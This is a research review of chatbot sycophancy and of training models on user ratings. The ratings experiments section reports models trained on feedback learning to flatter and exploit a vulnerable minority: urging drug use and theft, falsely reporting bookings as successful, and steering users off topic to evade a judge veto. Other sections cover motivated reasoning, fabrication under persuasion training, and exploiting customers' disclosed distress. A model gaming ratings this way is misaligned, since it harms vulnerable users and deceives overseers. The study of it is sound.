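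In the experiment with labels, participants rated the same reply about 0.6 points lower in quality when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgment just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't prove that a reply did little harm.

The comparison exaggerates what people would experience in ordinary use. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint of the same study that they instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A decent adviser would usually do neither. People may simply dislike hearing that they behaved immorally, which is different from wanting flattery. The study had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

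In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who felt more justified after the chat may have been right. The imagined disputes give better evidence that the approving chatbot misled people, because a crowd had judged the same cases. The title mentions dependence, but the researchers measured a stated intention to use the chatbot for similar questions, which is weaker than being unable to do without it.

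Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem they cared about with a chatbot. One group used a chatbot that validated their views, another used one that challenged them, and a third used a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed answers. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee gives no effect sizes, but enjoyment and perceived learning favoured different chatbots, so a developer's choice would depend on which of the two they asked users about.

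In these experiments, each person used only one chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often valued its objectivity. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot seem to have known why they were choosing it, so developers could learn a good deal by asking users why they approve, rather than only whether they do.

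*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 experiment with about 1,500 people, found evidence to the contrary. After discussing a decision with a chatbot, participants chose whether to have the same one for a future conversation. The choice had a real consequence for a randomly selected 1% of them. Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not that the researchers had made some more sycophantic than others. They did not prefer the more sycophantic version.

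These results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared an ordinary chatbot with one that flattered more. Hall and Hart's default chatbot already worked much like their validating one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which studied everyday tasks, participants gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47, but did not rate the ordinary version significantly differently from the sycophantic ones. People seem to penalise disagreement more reliably than they reward extra flattery. If so, ratings would mainly discourage a developer from making an already agreeable chatbot more critical. The exception to this pattern is the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot when a neutral one was available, perhaps because they could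 compare the two directly.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also suggests that ratings can show a difference that usage doesn't. Discussions averaged 3.57 exchanges (a message and a reply) with the objective chatbot and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one. A developer tracking conversation length would have seen almost no difference, even though one chatbot had clearly annoyed people more.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

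Perhaps only careless people let an agreeable chatbot mislead them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to test this. Their simulated user reasons perfectly by Bayes's rule, which sets out how much each new piece of evidence should change a belief. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts undecided. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

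1. The user states an opinion, picking each side as often as her current belief warrants. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood, as a news story about one child's bad reaction would.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π it flatters her, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
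4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

A user who trusts the chatbot treats every report as a randomly chosen fact. A report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a report that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, her odds are 1.5¹², about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery and counted how often it occurred within 100 rounds.

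An impartial chatbot almost never misled the user. A chatbot that always flattered her did so in half of the conversations, because it pushed her further in whichever direction she first leaned. Flattery in only a tenth of replies raised the rate significantly. The chatbot agrees with her latest statement, which makes her more likely to repeat it, and then the chatbot agrees again. This happens even though the chatbot has no aim of persuading her of anything. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often than the flattering one.

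Forbidding the chatbot to invent things helps but does not solve the problem. Suppose it always flatters the user but may report only true facts, and each time it chooses between two facts that each have a 60% chance of suggesting that vaccines are safe. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts suggest safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So it supports her false opinion 64% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, it reports a fact suggesting danger only if both do, which happens 16% of the time. Once she is 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous, about 59% of the true facts she hears support that belief, although only 40% of the available facts do.

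The researchers then warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering her. She started with no idea how often it did so, and inferred both the facts and the amount of flattery from its replies. Warned users usually detected a heavy flatterer and stopped learning much from it. Spirals became much rarer, but a chatbot that flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies still produced significantly more of them than an impartial one. A flatterer would agree with the user, but so would an honest chatbot if she were right, so even a perfect reasoner cannot always tell the two apart when flattery is occasional. For the warned user, a flatterer restricted to true facts was more dangerous than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

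A general property of Bayes's rule limits this remaining risk. An undecided user who understands the chatbot's strategy correctly can reach odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she thought equally likely. That risk is small for one person, but it could still affect many users of a popular product. The limit is also not guaranteed to hold for real people. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect during their own delusional episodes that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on spiralling.

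The simulated user gives no ratings, but a person who is 99% sure of something has good reason to approve of replies that support it, and she believes she is rating them for accuracy. This is consistent with the high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found among people who had visibly adopted false beliefs. A developer therefore cannot assume that compromised ratings come only from people who were already ill or gullible.

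### What delusional conversations look like

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came through a support group. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where they could identify the model, and used another AI model to label them. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. The sycophancy figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted summaries of what the user had just said as sycophantic. These summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and good counsellors also use them often. Human checkers and the AI labeller agreed only moderately overall.

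Much as in the simulation, chatbots in the logs often took up a user's idea, restated it in grander terms and told the user how much it mattered, giving the user a bigger idea to bring back. But the simulation covers only beliefs, while these users had also formed bonds with the chatbot. Every participant expressed romantic or platonic affection for it and treated it as sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express romantic interest in return and to claim or imply that it was sentient.

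After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations also lasted more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far along they already were. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, they lasted more than 50% longer. Chai's simplest labelling rule counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it, so a chatbot's false declaration of love could be followed by a long run of positive labels.

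The declarations may not have caused the extra length, since someone who is falling in love with a chatbot will talk to it for longer anyway. The study also can't show how common such episodes are, because all 19 people had reported harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. Finding out what separates these users from the rest would require comparing them with people who talked to the same chatbots for just as long and came to no harm.

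### How far ordinary users' beliefs move

Evidence from broader groups is mixed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments, one with 1,183 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, talking to any of the chatbots raised people's confidence slightly, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The sycophantic chatbots did not raise it significantly more than the objective one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, chatbot advice made people's choices less polarised.

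The topic of the conversation may explain part of this. Someone asking about a quarrel with their sister has a greater personal stake in being right than someone choosing between two options in an experiment, and only the user and the chatbot are there to judge the quarrel. The results also depend on what the chatbot adds. An agreeable chatbot can moderate a user's view, even while praising it, by mentioning something the user overlooked.

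All of these experiments were too short to show how months of use would affect someone's beliefs. None reproduced the heavy use seen in a delusional spiral, when the user may return to one subject for hours a day. But in the study by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation changed how participants judged their own quarrels, so a developer cannot assume that the chatbot has not influenced a new user's ratings.

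### Wanting a chatbot and benefiting from it

Dependence could make people's ratings unreliable even when they believe nothing false. Sharma and colleagues found people in their sample of Claude conversations who consulted the chatbot before almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about running out of messages, and some had tried to act independently but came back. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Some of these people may have had no better option, and a thumbs-up from them could accurately reflect the help they received. Judging whether it does requires knowing how they would have fared without the chatbot.

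In *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT report a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. They assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, and asked them to use it every day. The heaviest users ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and spent less time with other people.

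However, participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or both. Because only voice and text were randomly assigned, we can compare their effects, but we can't measure the effect of an extra hour of use a day. The finding is still relevant to engagement signals, because the people who contribute most to total usage are, on average, doing worse than the others.

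In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and followed people who used it for a month. Participants showed signs of continuing to want the chatbot, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, that participants often acted on a chatbot's advice but that doing so did not improve their well-being.

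People in these trials wanted something that did not measurably improve their well-being, which is also true of many harmless pastimes. A month may be too short for benefits to appear, and measures of well-being may miss practical gains such as a finished job application. The trials do not justify treating an ordinary user's wish to return as a symptom, but they do show that the wish can persist without the benefit a developer might infer from it.

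## What a model learns when some of its raters can be exploited

Only a small share of a chatbot's users may have been misled or made dependent by it, but their ratings can still affect what a model learns. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are gameable, meaning that a model can get high ratings from them through flattery, deception or other harmful means. Each user rates one reply on a scale from 0 to 1. The gameable users rate a validating reply 1.0 and an honest one 0.3, while the other 980 rate a validating reply 0.2 and an honest one 0.7.

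| Policy | Ratings from the 980 | Ratings from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 686 | 6 | 692 |
| Validates everyone | 196 | 20 | 216 |
| Validates only the gameable users | 686 | 20 | 706 |

The highest-scoring policy is honest with almost everyone and flatters the 20 people flattery can harm. It raises the average rating by only 2%, from 0.692 to 0.706. A developer seeing this in an A/B test would probably take it for a modest improvement, and 98% of users would notice no change.

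The model has to tell the two groups apart, but it doesn't have to do so perfectly. If p is the probability that a particular user is gameable, given what the conversation reveals, then

expected rating for validation = 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p)

expected rating for honesty = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p).

Validation scores higher once p, the probability that the user is gameable, exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. The highest-scoring policy therefore also flatters some people who would have preferred honesty. When only 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be more than 35 times as common among them as among other users to push p past that threshold. A user's statement that they trust the chatbot more than their doctor might be a strong enough cue, but one ambiguous sentence would not be.

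### Four scenarios with simulated users

Training might never find the policy that would score best by these numbers. Williams and colleagues tested whether it does in a November 2024 study. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation.

| Scenario | Situation | What the model learned to do |
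|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or an urge to steal | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
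| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. Other AI models played the users. In most scenarios, a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies in the advice scenario, where Llama was not realistic enough.

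The researchers told these simulated users what to like. One gameable therapy user, for example, wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, and users in the booking scenario disliked errors. In the advice scenario, users who took the harmful step then had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

Each round of training had three steps:

1. The current model talked to the simulated users, who rated its replies.
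2. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings and a thumbs-down to the sixteenth with the lowest. The rest received no label.
3. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, the method that learns from single replies marked desirable or undesirable, and began the next round with the new model.

They repeated this until the average rating stopped rising. Labelling only the extremes imitates real products, where most people rate nothing. A small group with extreme reactions can therefore supply more than its share of the labels.

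At first, every simulated user could be exploited. The untrained model behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice scenario. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO doesn't search for new strategies. The model has to produce a slightly more indulgent reply by chance before training can make such replies more common.

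In one therapy conversation after training, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about taking medication from work to sell. The model called the plan clever, described it as a temporary loan and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing. In the booking scenario, the model often falsely claimed that a booking had succeeded. These habits also spread to situations not used in training, and a model trained only on the advice scenario consistently lied about bookings.

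The same kinds of behaviour appeared in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, training only on the highest-rated conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### Targeting a small minority

Real users would not all want a therapist to endorse their gambling, so the researchers mixed gameable users with users who rewarded honest advice. Each therapy conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users made their own decisions.

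When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still encouraged harmful behaviour in conversations with them but behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they made up a much larger share of the population.

In a further test, a model trained with 10% gameable users received the same message twice, with different notes on the sender's character traits. The sender was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and could hardly stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family, it suggested exercise and meditation.

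A companion post, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, suggests that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. A model can learn facts about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data, and it may learn about a rare type of user in the same way. If so, a popular product is at greater risk than a small one with the same share of vulnerable users. Psychosis and mania are rare among ChatGPT's users but could still supply many examples, although the experiments did not show that targeting would emerge at a share that far below 2%.

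Describing a user as gullible gives the model an obvious clue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with other clues, this time making half of the users gameable:

- **Clear messages.** With no notes but a first message that made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with notes.
- **Ambiguous messages.** With no notes and an ambiguous first message, it struggled to tell users apart from one message but had no trouble after two exchanges.
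- **Identical messages.** With identical first messages for both groups, it had to rely on what users wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
- **Favourite colours.** With notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned that people who liked red were gameable and people who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful.

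Deleting sensitive labels from a user's profile would therefore offer limited protection, since a model can use anything else that correlates with being gameable. However, the subtle clues worked in a population where half of the users were gameable. With the invented ratings above, a model that knew nothing about a user would score higher there by validating them, because 50% is above the 42% threshold. If only 2% of users were gameable, the model would first need strong evidence that a particular user was one of them. The researchers also expect the error rates to change with the share of gameable users. They showed targeting of a very small minority and targeting by subtle clues only in separate experiments.

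### Safety data and vetoes

The researchers first tried to reduce the harm by mixing conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, into each round of training. Even when such data made up 75% of the training examples, it reduced the harm only slightly in some scenarios and hardly at all in therapy. PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset from another group, did little better. This is probably because a model can fit both the safety data and the user feedback by behaving well on ordinary prompts while still exploiting users the safety data doesn't cover.

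The second remedy was a veto. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and flagged the harmful ones, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions:

- **Generic veto.** The judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and the researchers discarded any conversation that it flagged.
- **Constitutional veto.** The judge gave the same kind of verdict after reading a long list of principles on matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice.
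- **Five-point veto.** The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded everything above 2.
- **Negative training.** The judge used the generic instructions, but the researchers kept the flagged conversations as examples of what to avoid.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked reliably and no version was clearly best. The benefits of the five-point scale and negative training were not additive.

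In the booking scenario, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer people away from booking, for example by suggesting other dates or questioning whether the trip was a good idea. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the error, and the veto ruled out lying, so changing the subject was the best remaining way to please them. A traveller will probably discover a false confirmation eventually, but may never realise that the chatbot raised doubts about the weather because its booking tool had failed.

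The researchers had expected the veto to work here because they had let the judge see the failed tool call and had told it that the user couldn't see the call and that hiding an error counted as deception.

In the booking and advice scenarios, the judge missed subtle steering, so harmful conversations remained in the training data. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the conversations that passed the judge were mostly harmless, but the model still became harmful.

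They attribute the second failure to the model extrapolating from borderline cases. Suppose a man wants to go to the casino. One reply tells him that it's his decision and another urges him to stay at home. Both pass the veto, but he gives the first a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. Training on many such comparisons makes the model more indulgent in general, and it can then write replies more indulgent than any in its training data. The judge discards those replies, but in three of the four versions nothing in training corrects the model for writing them. If this explanation is right, a developer must not only remove harmful examples but also make sure that users don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of the acceptable replies.

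### What standard tests and reasoning traces revealed

To see whether a developer could catch the problem before release, the researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test asks quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes. The second asks for feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution, sometimes adding that the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences.

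Sycophancy and toxicity scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. Both rose a little after training on the therapy and politics scenarios, while sycophancy fell after training on the advice scenario. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

These tests don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. When a user with no profile asked the therapy model whether to try methamphetamine, the model advised against it. After the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and treated its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug. A test on typical conversations would include a few such users, but averaging could still hide the problem. If a model encourages harm in 80% of conversations with the 2% of users who are gameable, and in 1% of conversations with everyone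 else, the overall rate is only about 2.6%.

Safety data lowered the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but left most of the harm in therapy conversations in place. A developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had fixed the problem.

The researchers also asked a therapy model to reason in a scratchpad hidden from the user, which they had not done in training. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the facts. In an extreme case, according to its notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually insisting that the doctors were wrong. Occasionally, it openly described how it would exploit the user's dependence.

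Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later saw motivated reasoning emerge when a model's instructions conflicted with what reinforcement learning had rewarded.

The traces are weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The prompt also repeatedly asked the model for the motive behind each motive, which may have drawn out more dramatic explanations. But asking such a model to reason first is a poor safeguard, since reasoning changed its decision to encourage harm only once in the examples the researchers examined.

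### Simulated users, small models and chosen scenarios

The most obvious objection is that the raters were simulated. The researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies, and the model then learned to produce such replies. The researchers respond that the results would hold if only a small minority of real users gave similar feedback, for example because they wanted validation, didn't foresee the consequences or couldn't see what the chatbot did. This is more plausible because real users later gave above-average ratings to distorting conversations with Claude, though nobody rated an honest alternative.

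Simulated users are also more consistent than people. Accidents and changes of mood affect real ratings, and many vulnerable people may never leave a rating. Noise would slow the learning, but perhaps less than the 2% gain in the opening calculation suggests. Within the gameable group, the average rating rises from 0.3 to 1.0. Once a model can recognise the group, that difference is large enough to be detectable despite considerable noise.

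The researchers say they used simulations because of the cost and ethical problems of testing on real people, which would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might encourage them to take drugs or gamble. They also point to a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince annotators that wrong answers were right. This supports the general mechanism with real people, but it isn't direct evidence of targeting, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

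The models were small even for 2024. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, and they regard the Gemma results as a lower bound because they tuned the training for those models less carefully. A larger model would probably also be better at noticing who is vulnerable, but it might have more thorough safety training to overcome, so the effect of size is hard to predict from these experiments. The researchers also tried optimising ratings over conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to increase the harm, so the effect of optimising over long conversations remains unknown.

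The scenarios made harmful behaviour unusually rewarding. The booking tool failed every time, and the assistant was told in its instructions that users would not learn of an error unless it mentioned one. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would. The experiments do show this, but a developer can't use them to work out the risk for a particular product, especially if the developer combines user ratings with other rewards or, like Nie and colleagues at Meta, keeps predicted thumbs-ups out of direct reinforcement learning.

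The researchers also mention that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but companionship apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and nobody has shown that the training caused the replies.

### Later experiments

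Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most similar later experiment in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They had a slightly newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model talk to simulated therapy users, some of whom were "biased" and gave flawed feedback. They trained the model either with KTO or to copy the highest-rated conversations, then measured how often its answers contradicted its own reasoning on a general test of deception. Before this training, the rate was 26.9%.

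| Share of biased users | Deception after KTO | Deception after copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 31.1% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 32.2% | 36.5% |

The effect of a biased minority was small and uneven. The rate was between 10% and 20% with both methods, so some of the differences may be noise. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, a biased minority of 5% lowered the score from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO. Hu and colleagues did not check whether the model treated biased users differently, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the targeting result. They do support a related worry, that feedback from a minority can make a model slightly less honest in general.

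El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful or misleading content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, though often from a low base. In sales pitches from Alibaba's Qwen model, for example, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. In the other two comparisons, both of social media posts by the Llama model, disinformation fell.

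They then showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the Llama model before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what a model learns from simulated approval can appeal to real people, at least in advertising. This does not show that people liked the false claims, since the probe found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of that model's pitches. The model also could not target particular customers, because every simulated customer saw the same pitches. The pitch that most of them preferred became the training example, so a gameable 2% could hardly ever have decided the outcome.

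Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical criminal trials and earned a reward for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Each model had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check which claims it had made up. Against a juror who was hard to persuade, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Like an approving user, the juror rewarded persuasive falsehoods that it had not detected.

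Some remedies worked better here than in the 2024 study. The best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small number of clean demonstrations and a penalty for each kind of misconduct. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help alone. The combination may have worked partly because its penalties were for specific tactics, whereas the 2024 judges mostly looked for harm in general. But it may not carry over to ordinary conversations, because checking a fabrication against a list of evidence is much easier than recognising a doubtful remark about the weather as manipulation.

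None of these three experiments used real users' ratings for training, and the models trained on simulated feedback were all smaller than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma from 2024. The experiments make it more credible that optimising for approval can encourage dishonesty, but the evidence that models learn to single out a small vulnerable group still comes mainly from Williams and colleagues.

### Personalisation and memory

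A chatbot can use the same personal details to tailor its replies and to identify users who will reward flattery. With memory, it can combine clues that would each be too weak to identify these users.

In the opening example, a clue had to be more than 35 times as common among gameable users for validation to increase the model's expected reward. Suppose instead that each conversation reveals one independent clue that is only twice as common among them. One clue raises the probability that a user is gameable from 2% to about 4%. Six clues together are 64 times as common among gameable users, which raises the probability to 57%, above the 42% threshold. The model can therefore target this user only if it remembers all six conversations.

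Memory isn't essential, since two exchanges were enough in one of the 2024 experiments. The researchers used profile notes partly to represent what a model might learn about a user during a very long conversation. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but here ordinary feedback creates one unintentionally. The researchers expect, but did not test, that the problem would be worse if a developer trained a separate version of the model for each user, because each version could adapt more closely to that person's weaknesses.

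Other evidence is mixed on whether feedback teaches models to treat users differently. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained models on artificial feedback from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, with each user's party stated. They then asked new survey questions and changed only the user's party. Mistral-7B changed its answers to about 19–24% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B to only 3–4%. A third model with 20 billion parameters gave inconsistent results. Each model was trained only once, so the differences between the models may not reflect their size or design.

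In a separate experiment, two copies of a model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned mainly from one party's feedback, but on only 3.8% when both learned from the whole population's. Pooling feedback would not prevent targeting, however. The 2024 therapy model learned from a pooled population and still behaved differently with different users.

When instructed to pursue a goal, current models can already exploit what people disclose. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

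Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's preferred option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed that option in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was no problem, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot.

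These models were following instructions and did not learn the behaviour from ratings. The experiment therefore shows that the ability to use personal disclosures against people is common, and that at least one recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, seldom does so even when told to promote an option. It can't show whether training on user feedback would lead models to do this, or whether GPT-6.1-sol would still do it seldom after such training.

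Jiang and colleagues also found that AI judges without special training, including models much newer than GPT-4o-mini, were at most 62% accurate on average at recognising exploitative replies, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. These results fit the failure of the 2024 vetoes to catch subtle steering.

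Users' ratings may not reveal that a chatbot has steered them toward a worse choice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from a chatbot with a hidden objective. The odds that they would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the chatbot as helpful.

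## Which of a person's changing preferences to train on

To discard bad ratings, a developer has to decide which ratings are good, and that is hard when the user's preferences have changed. Alice would at first have rated her assistant poorly for soothing her worries about junk food, but later she rates it highly for doing so. The developer could train on what she wanted before the assistant influenced her, what she wants at each moment, what she thinks at the end, or what she would have wanted if she had never used the assistant. These choices can produce very different assistants.

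### A model in which the scoring can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. An AI system acts step by step, each action affects the state of the world, and a fixed function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues extend this model so that the person doing the scoring can change too. It has these parts:

- s is the state of the outside world, such as the conversation so far.
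- θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- a is the AI's action, such as a reply.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world and the person will be in states s′ and θ′ at the next step, given their present states and the AI's action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happened in that step.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the scores.

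A person in one cognitive state can score events that happen while they are in another. For example, Alice can judge today whether she wants to be soothed next year. Let θ_t be the person's cognitive state at step t, with θ_0 at the start and θ_H at the end, and let R(θ, t) be the score the person in state θ gives to step t. The developer has to decide which θ to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state the person could reach.

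Even if the developer treats θ as one more fact about the world, they must still decide whether to score the soothing reply according to Alice's contented state or her earlier one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed them and in his natural state if it did nothing. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

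| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and training maximises real-time reward, so he scores each step according to the state he is in at the time. Doing nothing gives a total of 10H over H steps. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives −100 at the first step, while he still hates them, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. Over two steps, doing nothing is better, with a total of 20 against 0. Over three, showing him theories is better, with 100 against 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. With any horizon of three steps or more, the policy that maximises real-time reward therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

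If the developer instead uses Bob's initial preferences to score every step, each theory scores −100 whatever he later thinks of it, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his preferences, each theory scores 100 and each step without one scores −100, so the system keeps him as he is. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him again despite his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because as a conspiracy theorist he would ask for more theories.

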